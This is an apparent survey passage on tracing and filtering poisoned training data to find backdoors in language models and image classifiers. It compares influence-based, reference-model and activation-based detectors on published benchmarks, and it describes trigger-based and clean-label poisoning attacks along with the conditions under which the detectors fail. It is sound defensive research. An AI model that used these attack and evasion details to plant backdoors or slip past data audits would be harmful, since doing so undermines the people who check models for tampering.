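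The influence function predicts only half of this rise. The Hessian is $\sum x^2 = 8$ and the loss gradient of the attacker's point is $-x(y-\theta x) = 4$, so the predicted rise is $4/8 = 0.5$.

The estimate is too small because it uses a Hessian that still includes the removed point. That point's share of the Hessian is its leverage, $h = x^2/\sum x^2 = 4/8$. Removing the point multiplies the Hessian by $1-h$, so the true effect is the estimate multiplied by $1/(1-h)$, which here is 2. The same correction applies in linear regression with many features, where $h = x^\top H^{-1} x$.

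Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of removing a group by multiplying each example's influence by its own $1/(1-h)$ and adding up the results. This correction matters most when a model has at least about as many features as training examples, because a single example can then have high leverage.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence functions on logistic regression models that classified photographs, sounds and emails, mostly using features from pretrained networks. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitted the model, and compared the actual changes with the predictions. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the change, while the rescaled predictions were close to the actual change in nearly every case. The ordinary scores would still rank groups correctly if all examples had similar leverage,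 but they misranked groups on a task that separated cats from dogs, because the size of the error depended on how the researchers had chosen the group.

They also tried a very simple poison, a test image added to the training set with the wrong label, such as a car labelled "truck". The rescaled score predicted the effect of removing that image much more accurately. But they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning, and they tested it only on logistic regression.

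One condition in their proof may explain why the effect of removing a group of poisoned examples remains hard to estimate. The proof bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and a Newton step, a more exact calculation that recomputes the Hessian for each group. The bound is useful only if different examples move the weights in largely unrelated directions, but poisoned examples that share a trigger are likely to move them in the same direction.

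Suppose the attacker in the regression above replaces the single point with four points at $x=1$, $y=-1$. The slope is again 0, and removing all four again raises it to 1, but each point now has a leverage of only 1/8. Ordinary influence predicts a total rise of $4 \times 1/8 = 0.5$, and rescaled influence predicts $4 \times 1/7 \approx 0.57$. Rescaled influence gives the exact effect of removing any one point, but the sum misses almost half the effect of removing all four. A Newton step for the whole group would give the correct answer, but the defender would have to already know which points belong to it.

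### Cheaper relatives

Several methods simplify the influence formula or replace part of it. In the table, $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of a training step.

| Method | Score for example *k* | Change to the model that the score approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $-\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k$ | the example counts slightly more, and training settles at a new minimum |
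| Gradient similarity | $-\eta\,\nabla B^\top \nabla \ell_k$ | the finished model takes one more training step on the example |
| TracIn | the same product, summed over saved checkpoints | the model takes such steps at several points during training |
| TRAK | an influence score from compressed gradients | roughly as for the influence function |
| Representation similarity | $\phi(q)^\top \phi(x_k)$ | a final linear layer moves towards the example, whatever its label |

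TracIn uses gradients computed before the model has fully learned the poison, when the poisoned examples still have large gradients. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then builds a small substitute for the Hessian from the shortened gradients.

Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations $\phi$ on a test input *q* with those on a training input $x_k$, without using gradients. It finds training examples that the model represents similarly to the test input, but ignores whether those examples taught the model a right or a wrong answer.

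*Daunce*, whose removal tests on mathematics problems appear in the previous section, computes a similar score without taking gradients with respect to the original model's weights. The researchers fine-tune many slightly perturbed copies of a model on random subsets of the data and record each copy's loss on every training example and on the test input. An example's score is the covariance, across the copies, between its loss and the loss on the test input. A derivation in the paper shows that, for small perturbations, the expected covariance is proportional to the same product of gradient, inverse Hessian and gradient that appears in the influence function.

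On CIFAR-10, the scores only weakly predicted the results of retraining. Their linear datamodeling score levelled off at about 0.16 as the number of copies grew, but this was comparable to the score of an EK-FAC influence function and better than TRAK's.

### What exactly a score estimates

These methods often rank the same training examples differently, and researchers tend to blame approximation errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many of the disagreements have another cause: the methods estimate different quantities. In their framework, a question about influence is complete only when it specifies three things:

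- the *behaviour*, meaning the number whose change is of interest, such as the loss on a test input or the raw score (logit) for one answer;
- the *intervention*, such as deleting the example or letting it count more;
- the *training process* that turns the changed data into a changed model, such as a single step or training from scratch.

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing pictures for which they could calculate the answers almost exactly. They varied one component at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they measured the correct label's logit instead of the loss, τ was 0.41. When they replaced a single training step with full re-optimisation, τ was 0.04. These values don't measure which ranking is more accurate, since the two rankings in each pair were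 correct answers to different questions.

The choice of intervention mattered less here. Ranking examples by the effect of deleting them gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of upweighting them very slightly (τ = 0.98). But in a small neural network, the agreement between the two rankings was close to zero. This is discouraging for a method derived from upweighting, because a defender wants to know the effect of deletion. However, Li and colleagues could only approximate deletion in the network.

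Whether a backdoor attack succeeds is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so a defender using any gradient-based method has to measure something else instead, usually loss.

### Backdoors in language models

Li and colleagues tested several substitutes on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, with an explanation before each answer. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt contained both a specific context label and a trigger phrase, and the final answer was wrong. Another 500 examples contained the trigger phrase with a different context label and kept the correct answer, as decoys for methods that only search for the trigger. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions and was about 94% accurate otherwise.

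Each method started from triggered test questions and the attacker's answers. For each method, Li and colleagues removed the 500 training examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The table also includes AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the poisoned examples are near the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.1 here because a tenth of the data is poisoned.

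| Method | Behaviour measured | AUPRC | Poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | logit of the attacker's answer | 0.872 | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn | its margin over the best rival answer | 0.782 | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn | loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn | loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11.3% | 79.5% |
| Gradient similarity | logit of the attacker's answer | 0.221 | 22.3% | 79.5% |
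| TRAK | logit of the attacker's answer | 0.193 | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| Representation similarity | none | 0.492 | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Random choice | none | 0.105 | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Removal of all the poison | – | – | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn went from near-perfect to useless when only the measured behaviour changed. The poison altered one letter at the end of each response and left the explanation unchanged, so a loss averaged over the whole response dilutes the signal, and a loss on the explanation misses it completely. When the explanations were corrupted and the answers were correct, gradient similarity instead scored higher using the loss on the explanation (0.596) than using the answer margin (0.242).

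The retraining results resemble the saturation described in the previous section. TracIn with the answer margin missed about 127 of the 500 poisoned examples, yet removing the ones it found eliminated the backdoor as completely as removing all the poison would have. Gradient similarity found about 111, twice as many as chance, and removing them changed almost nothing. The two results in the middle of the table are averages over three training runs that varied widely. Retraining after removal is therefore a good test of whether a repair works but a coarse measure of how well a method finds poison.

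Representation similarity selected 21% of the decoys, twice as many as random choice, while TracIn with the answer logit selected almost none. An investigator who relied on similar activations would have wrongly flagged many harmless examples because they contained the same phrase.

The results were similar on Gemma-2-9B, where TracIn with the answer logit reached 0.855. On Llama-3.1-8B, which learned a weaker backdoor that worked 49% of the time, the same combination reached only 0.464, while representation similarity reached 0.626.

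An earlier paper from the same research group describes a method that combines activations and gradients. In representation gradient tracing, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, build a signature for each example from two parts:

1. They take the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read.
2. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which describes how the internal state would have to change to produce that response.
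3. They join the two and rank training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad output.

The researchers take the signatures from a single layer: the one at which activations change most from one layer to the next, or the last layer if there is no clear choice.

The backdoor test used 5,000 instruction-following examples, 5% of which were poisoned by adding the prefix "TY" to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in all three models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper's method ranked the 250 poisoned examples almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 1.000 for each model. Seven variants of gradient-based methods, including TracIn and influence functions, scored between 0.038 and 0.113, where chance was about 0.05.

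Li and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to response length. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be larger for short responses, so a method that multiplies gradients may favour short examples regardless of content. The gradient-based methods did much better when the poison consisted of factual errors. When 100 of 1,000 examples gave the symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag, influence functions scored between 0.518 and 0.656, though the new method still scored at least 0.988.

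The perfect backdoor scores came from an easy test, because every poisoned prompt began with the same token and no clean prompt did. A method that only recognised the token would have found all the poison. A test with decoys would be harder. There is some reason to expect the method to pass one, because a similar combination of signals worked in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* Li and colleagues added signals from the training answer and the measured behaviour to representation similarity, which raised its AUPRC for finding wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984. Neither signal helped much alone. However, that experiment did not include a backdoor.

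The methods above all need the model's weights or activations, but *Daunce* needs only losses or token probabilities and a way to fine-tune, so the researchers could apply it to OpenAI models through the company's public interface. They inserted the word "BlackMagic" into 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and replaced those examples' answers with a refusal. For randomly chosen queries that triggered the refusal, the training examples that *Daunce* ranked highest consistently included poisoned ones. *Daunce* reports only individual cases, with no detection rate or false positive rate, so the results show that tracing through such an interface is possible but not how reliable it is.

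### Backdoors in image classifiers

With image classifiers it is easy to alter the failing input and see which influences change. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, use this to improve on EK-FAC influence scores, which often give many clean images high scores along with the poisoned ones. They start with a single test image that the attack has made the model misclassify:

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the wrong prediction.
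2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, pair it with a random label, and compute the influences again.
3. Repeat this with several different alterations.
4. Flag a training image if its influence falls by more than a threshold under nearly all of them.

The alterations are meant to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The influence of poisoned images then collapses every time, while the influence of clean images changes in no consistent direction.

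The researchers tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, poisoning between 0.25% and 1% of the training images. BadNet adds a small patch and a false label, as in the stop-sign example. The frequency-trigger attack adds a faint pattern across the whole image, also with a false label. Witches' Brew makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image.

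| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: precision | EK-FAC: true positive rate | Δ-Influence: precision | Δ-Influence: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
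| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

After Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. Removing the images flagged by EK-FAC had the same result in only three of the six. Accuracy on clean images barely fell, even though most of the deleted images were clean. For example, the method flagged roughly 4,300 images in CIFAR-100 to find the 125 with the frequency trigger.

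Precision improves when the defender has more misclassified test images. In an experiment on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, 10% of the training images carried a BadNet patch. Precision rose from 49.0% with one misclassified test image to 66.7% with five, and barely improved further with ten.

On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, but removing what it flagged ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6% of the poison left the attack intact. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the poisoned images caused almost all of the attack's effect. They may be right, but the removal of clean images could also explain the result. At a precision of 3.3%, the flagged set would have contained around 2,800 clean images as well as 97 poisoned ones, while the other set contained no clean images. The method had selected those clean images for their influence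 on this one prediction, and Ilyas and colleagues showed with datamodels that removing well-chosen clean images can be enough to change a prediction. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would distinguish between the two explanations.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much less certain the model would be about a prediction without certain training examples. They approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. Two images count as similar in this model if the same small change in the weights would alter the network's outputs for both. The score of a group of examples *S* is the information lost by removing it from the training set *D*:

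$$I(S) = \tfrac12 \log \frac{v_{D \text{ without } S}}{v_D}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the prediction on the test image. The group is scored as a whole, so near-duplicates do not each get full credit for the same information. Trying every possible group would take far too long, so the method adds one example at a time, choosing whichever adds most to the score.

In their backdoor test, Tailor and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each of the ten classes had its own small black-and-white patch, with 50 poisoned images per class. For each triggered test image, they counted how many of the 50 matching training images a method placed in its top 50. Their method found all of them. Representation similarity found 98.5%, an EK-FAC influence function 5.8%, and TRAK 0.9%, which is no better than random choice.

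The near-perfect result of representation similarity suggests that the patch made this search easy too. Tailor and colleagues also follow a protocol that searches only training images of one class. This fits the 1.1% that random choice achieved, since a search of all 50,000 images would give about 0.1%. Once the network is trained, the variance that their score uses does not depend on the training labels, so the score could have trouble separating poisoned images from correctly labelled decoys with the same patch.

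### Why papers rank the methods differently

TracIn reached an AUPRC of 0.872 on backdoored language models in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* but no more than 0.066 in the earlier *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, although the models were of similar size and the papers come from the same group. Much of the gap probably comes from the behaviour measured, since the later paper got its high score from the logit of a single answer letter, while the earlier one describes gradients averaged over whole responses. Other differences must also have contributed, because TracIn still scored 0.481 in the later experiment when it used the loss on the whole response. The earlier experiment changed the sentiment of free text, poisoned half as large a share of the data and used different fine-tuning settings.

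Papers also measure success in different ways. *Δ-Influence* reports that EK-FAC found 67.1% of the BadNet images in CIFAR-10, while Tailor and colleagues report 5.8% for very similar images. The first figure is based on every image above a threshold, which at a precision of 2.8% means about 12,000 of the 50,000 training images. The second is based on only the top 50. A method that ranks most of the poison in the top quarter of the data but little of it at the very top could produce both results.

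No single measure of model behaviour works best for every method. Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of CIFAR-10 and tried to find the mislabelled examples. Switching from the loss to the logit of the correct class raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602. The same change lowered the score of an influence function with another approximation to the inverse Hessian from 0.535 to 0.421. If a paper runs all the competing methods with the default loss, a different default might therefore reverse their ranking.

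Representation gradient tracing, Δ-Influence and the Bayesian method each performed best in the paper that introduced it. None of those papers tested the other two methods, and each method exploits a different feature of the data: a shared first token, an image that tolerates blurring, and a patch unique to each class. A test comparing all three would need decoys, several measured behaviours and retraining after removal. The experiment on science questions has all of these but does not include the three methods.

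### The need for an observed failure

Every backdoor result above starts from an output that the attacker wanted and the defender has already noticed, such as a classifier labeling a stop sign as a speed-limit sign or a language model refusing a harmless request. The method then traces that output back to the training data. *Δ-Influence* describes one such failure as the "logically unavoidable minimum" and expects it to come from users' reports or from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave before release. If neither turns up a triggered input, these methods cannot be applied.

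In their experiment on science questions, Li and colleagues measured how much TracIn depends on this input. When they removed the trigger from the questions but kept the attacker's answers, its AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.308. That is still three times chance, so the backdoor leaves a weak trace in the model's behaviour on ordinary questions, but to use it a defender would have to guess which wrong answers the attacker chose. With untriggered questions and correct answers, the AUPRC averaged 0.165 and varied too much between training runs to distinguish it from chance.

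Starting from a known poisoned training example instead of a failure is not always reliable. When Li and colleagues started from one poisoned image in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, their method found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. The poisoned images act together on the attacker's target and may have little influence on one another. The same approach did work on CIFAR-100.

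When poison lowers accuracy in general, trusted examples can replace an observed failure as the starting point for finding it. To find false labels, Li and colleagues looked for training examples that made the model worse at classifying 5,000 correctly labelled images. Removing the 10% that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 points. This method does not work for backdoors, because they leave performance on trusted examples unchanged.

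Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, go further towards removing the need for a reported failure by checking whether any unreported test input is the target of an attack. Their method looks for predictions that depend unusually strongly on a small group of training examples, as attacked predictions tend to. Ordinary influence scores hide this pattern because examples with large losses dominate them, and a model that has learned the poison has only small losses on it. They therefore divide each gradient by its size, so that only its direction counts. In experiments on images, text and speech, they found up to 100% of the poisoned examples with the rescaled scores, without flagging any clean ones.

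The defender no longer has to recognise a wrong output, but the method still has to examine an input that contains the trigger. A company that scans the requests its model receives could catch a backdoor the first time someone uses it. The same scan before release would miss the backdoor unless the test inputs contained the trigger.

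## Experiments that score each training example with a second model

A defender can search the training data for poisoned examples even before seeing the backdoor activate. The basic test is to look for examples that the suspect model fits much better than a reference model does.

Let $p_s$ and $p_r$ be the probabilities that the suspect model and the reference model give to an example's label. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, so the difference between the two losses is

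$$\text{gap} = \ell_r - \ell_s = \ln\frac{p_s}{p_r}$$

Here is the calculation for two invented training images, with a reference model that has seen neither:

| Training image | $p_s$ | $p_r$ | Suspect model's loss | Reference model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| Stop sign half covered in snow, labelled "stop" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

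A threshold of 2 would flag only the poisoned image. But suppose snow covered so much of the sign that the reference gave "stop" a probability of only 0.03, while the suspect model had memorised the picture during training. The gap would be 3.40, almost as large as for the poison, so the threshold would flag this clean image too. It would also miss clean-label poison, because a clean reference model recognises a cat with a hat as a cat, which makes the gap close to zero.

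The methods below each change part of this test, mostly to avoid needing a clean reference model of the same quality as the suspect.

### Checking answers against a small trusted model

With generated text, a defender can compare the answers themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, use a small existing model to filter fine-tuning data for a larger one. Their method, RFTC, has four steps:

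1. The reference model writes its own answer to each training prompt.
2. The defender splits the training answer into sentences and measures what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer.
3. If the share is below 10% for any sentence, the example is suspicious.
4. The defender clusters the suspicious answers by vocabulary, treats the loosest cluster as clean, and flags the rest.

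The last step relies on poisoned answers resembling one another. In the tests, the backdoor added a fixed sentence, such as "But this is a wrong answer," to an otherwise normal answer. The triggers were rare words (1% poisoning rate), pairs of interjections (2%) or a particular sentence structure (5%).

On two Chinese–English translation datasets and one dataset of conversational questions, RFTC found between 96% and nearly 100% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 0.0%. Filtering the data before fine-tuning Llama-2-7B reduced the attack success rate from 80%–99% to zero. The clustering step is essential because the reference model alone flagged 11% to 14% of the clean examples in one translation dataset.

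Detection was less reliable when poison was rare. In a sample of 10,000 translations with a poisoning rate of 1%, RFTC found only 65.4% of the examples with rare-word triggers. This attack used three malicious sentences, so a rate near two thirds suggests that the clustering grouped one of them with the clean answers. On datasets without poison, RFTC flagged 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples, as expected from a rule that flags every cluster except the loosest.

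The reference model doesn't have to be entirely clean. When Chen and colleagues planted a different backdoor in it, the filter worked as well as before. The filter would fail if the reference had the same backdoor as the training data, because it would produce the malicious sentence found in the poisoned examples. The method suits translation better than open-ended question answering, because two good translations of a sentence share many phrases, while two good answers to an open-ended question may share almost none.

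### Training a model to fit the poison

Defenders without a trusted model can still exploit the fact that a backdoor is often easier to learn than the real task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, and the loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data).

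Selecting the images with the lowest loss works badly because many clean images are also easy to learn. When the researchers selected the lowest 1% after 20 epochs, only 26% of the selected images were poisoned. They therefore changed the training so that whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, the next step pushes it back up. This keeps the loss of clean images near 0.5, but the loss of poisoned images still falls below that because the model learns them so quickly. With this change, all of the selected images were poisoned.

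All 500 selected images were poisoned, so the precision is perfect, but the true positive rate is only 10% because the training set contains 5,000 poisoned images. Deleting the 500 and retraining left the attack success rate at 100%. Anti-Backdoor Learning keeps them and raises the loss on them in the last part of training, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. This lowered the success rate of the same attack to 3.0%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rate averaged 7.7%, and the highest was 29.8%. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the success rates of six attacks were between 0% and 13.4% after this training.

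Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, turn a model that has learned the poison into the reference. This reverses the basic test, because a *low* loss under the reference is now the suspicious sign. Their method is called HARVEY:

1. Train a model normally for 20 epochs, and take the half of the data with the lowest loss as a first guess at the poison.
2. Train a new model on that guess, while raising its loss on the other half.
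3. Flag every example whose label the new model gives a probability above one half. Train it further on the flagged examples with the lowest loss, and repeat for several rounds.
4. Use the model from the first round to find clean examples among those flagged, and put them back.
5. Train the final model from scratch on everything that is not flagged.

Step 4 is needed because, after many rounds, the reference model fits most clean images of the attacker's target class as well as the poison.

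Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Five of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data. The sixth, a clean-label attack, poisoned half of the target class in CIFAR-10 and all of it in Tiny ImageNet. HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned examples in every test, and after retraining no attack succeeded more than 1.9% of the time. In the same tests, with Anti-Backdoor Learning, one attack still succeeded 55.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and one succeeded 99.99% of the time on Tiny ImageNet.

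HARVEY's false alarms are a bigger problem. Its published precision implies a false positive rate of about 2% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and at most about 1.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Even so, the final models were about as accurate as models trained without a defence.

A poisoning rate of 10% also makes the first step easy, because even a random half of the data would be 10% poisoned. If only 25 of 50,000 images were poisoned, the first guess would contain at most one poisoned image in a thousand, and the reference might learn an easy pattern in the clean images instead.

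### Following the loss through one training run

Anti-Backdoor Learning and HARVEY depend on poison being easy to learn. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, describes two attacks whose poison is not. The first is a partial backdoor, which works only on images of one class, such as aeroplanes. To plant it, the attacker also adds the trigger to some other images but leaves their labels correct, so the model has to learn a more complicated rule. The model's loss was often higher on the poison than on clean images. The second is Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs to poison only 0.05% of the data, and its poison always had a higher loss than clean images.

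Their own method, Telltale, looks at how an example's loss changes over a single training run, so the model's checkpoints serve as references for one another:

1. Train normally and record the loss of every example after each epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the model converged, because the remaining fluctuations separate poison from clean data more clearly.
3. Compress each sequence of losses with a small neural network.
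4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the sequence by the strength and timing of its fast and slow fluctuations.
5. Cluster the results and flag the examples that fall outside the main cluster.

| Data and attack | Share poisoned | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four attacks with false labels | 1% or 5% | 97.2–99.9% | 0.14–0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
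| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Tiny ImageNet, two attacks | 1% | 98.4–99.8% | 0.07–0.12% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, partial backdoor | 1% | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |

Without the Fourier transform, Telltale's false positive rate in one CIFAR-10 test rose to 40%. The clustering algorithm also matters, because it must allow for datasets that contain no poison. When Gao and colleagues substituted an algorithm that always forms two clusters, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset, compared with 1.24% for the unmodified Telltale.

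In two of the tests, the trained model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale had flagged, so most of these false alarms were images that were hard for the model to classify. Of the poisoned images that Telltale missed, 60% to 64% did not produce the attacker's label even with the trigger present. These images may contribute little to the backdoor, but the paper reports no attack success rate after filtering and retraining, so it is unclear whether the remaining poison is harmless.

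### Clean examples inside the suspect model

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) passes trusted images and training images through the suspect model and compares the activations, so it doesn't need a second set of losses. It assumes the defender has 30 clean images per class.

Let $h$ be the activations for one training image and $h_1, \dots, h_{30}$ those for the clean images with the same label. SCR finds the weighted average of the clean activations that comes closest to $h$ and subtracts it:

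$$r = h - \sum_{j=1}^{30} \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

The weights differ for each image. For a picture of a white cat on grass, they can fall mainly on clean images of white cats and of cats outdoors, so little should remain after the subtraction. A trigger that appears in none of the clean images should remain in $r$.

A large remainder is weak evidence of poisoning, because 30 images cannot cover everything a clean cat picture may contain. SCR therefore looks for a direction in which many remainders of one class are shifted. It examines a class more closely only if that shift is far larger than the typical shift across classes. Within such a class, it flags the images whose remainders point furthest in the shared direction, using the clean images to set the threshold.

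Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The table shows averages over the attacks. The control removed the same number of images from each class, chosen at random.

| Dataset | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success after SCR and retraining | After random removal and retraining |
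|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 1.96% | 0.54% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.43% | 0.08% | 66.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.23% | 0.12% | 59.6% |

SCR's true positive rate was at least 98.2% in every test. On every dataset, each of the eight rival detectors found less than 80% of the poison in at least one attack. SCR removed nothing from clean versions of the three datasets.

These low false positive rates depend on the assumption that the attacker has a single target class. Without the step that selects suspicious classes, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. That step compares each class with the median, so an attacker who targeted most classes would raise the median, and the targeted classes might not stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

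Thirty images per class can also add up to a large set, with 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Detection got worse when the researchers used only three or five per class.

### What a small false positive rate means

The HARVEY, Telltale and SCR papers all report CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, but no experiment compares the three methods directly. The numbers of clean images below are calculated from the published rates.

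| Method | Attack and share poisoned | Poison found | Clean images flagged, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARVEY | BadNets patch, 10% | 100% of 5,000 | 4,000 |
| SCR | BadNets patch, 1% | 98.2% of 500 | 500 |
| Telltale | BadNets patch, 1% | 99.9% of 500 | 80 |
| Telltale | Narcissus, 0.05% | 96.0% of 25 | 300 |
| Telltale | none | – | 620 |
| SCR | none | – | 0 |

In the Narcissus test, Telltale caught 24 of the 25 poisoned images, but more than 90% of the images it flagged were clean. Deleting all the flagged images would do little harm, but a company that used Telltale to identify malicious suppliers might accuse an innocent one, since Telltale also flagged 620 images in a clean dataset.

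The methods also make different mistakes. A clean reference model flags unusual clean images because its training data contained nothing like them. HARVEY's poisoned reference tends to flag ordinary images of the target class because it predicts that class too readily. Flags from both methods would therefore be stronger evidence that an image is poisoned than two flags from the same method, though nobody appears to have tested this combination.

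### When the trusted set contains poison

SCR and many other defences need examples that the defender knows to be clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that assume 100 or 1,000 such examples, and one that by default uses a fifth of the training set, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when a few poisoned examples get into this set. They chose five defences with different purposes:

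| Defence and measure | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set | Chance or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: poisoned images flagged | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD: AUROC for backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
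| MW-Net: accuracy despite false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

A single poisoned image made the first defence fail. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and the defender picks 100 examples at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned example is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

None of the five methods is described above, but SCR has the same kind of weak point. Some of the clean-label attacks in its tests poisoned 10% of the target class. If the defender had drawn the 30 reference images for that class at random from the suspect data, the chance that all of them were clean would have been $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If a reference image contained the trigger, SCR could reconstruct the trigger and subtract it, which would shrink the remainder it is meant to detect.

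Inspecting images by eye isn't a reliable way to find poison. Zeng and colleagues found that professional annotators were good at noticing false labels in poisoned images. But the annotators missed over 86% of the clean-label poison, according to Han and colleagues.

*META-SIFT* instead selects clean examples automatically by comparing losses. A model trained only on clean examples should have a high loss on poisoned ones, so the method searches for the split of the data where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. It gives every example a weight, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and keeps the examples that most clearly belong to the clean part. It may wrongly exclude hard clean examples, but this matters little because the defender needs only a small clean set. The selected sets contained no poison in tests against a wide range of attacks. However, they may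 contain mostly typical examples, and a reference model trained on those would be more likely to flag unusual clean data.

SAGE trains a network on a separate dataset to measure how similar two images are, then classifies each training image by its similarity to a few verified clean and verified poisoned images. The defender must therefore already have found some poisoned examples, perhaps while investigating an earlier incident. SAGE is based on the observation that an inspection thorough enough to confirm clean examples will probably turn up some poisoned ones too. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the data. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

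## Experiments that compare a suspect model with separately trained clean models

A defender who has a finished model but not its training data can still compare the model's behaviour with that of clean models built for the same task. Software engineers call this differential testing, where they give the same inputs to two programs that should behave identically and investigate any differences in the outputs. Two neural networks always differ somewhere, so the defender must also measure how much clean models disagree with one another.

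Suppose any two clean models give different labels to between 5% and 7% of the test inputs. A suspect model that disagrees with them on 15% stands out, while one that disagrees on 6% does not. Where a backdoored model falls depends on the inputs. Imagine one that disagrees with clean models on 6% of ordinary images and on every image with the trigger. If a share $q$ of the inputs contain the trigger, the total disagreement is

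$$0.06\,(1-q) + q$$

The disagreement rate is 6% when no inputs contain the trigger, 6.9% when 1% do, and 15.4% when 10% do. Even a defender who happened to include a few triggered images would see nothing unusual. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs either inputs that contain something close to it or a measure of disagreement sensitive enough to detect the backdoor's side effects on ordinary inputs.

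### Fourteen clean models and fourteen poisoned ones

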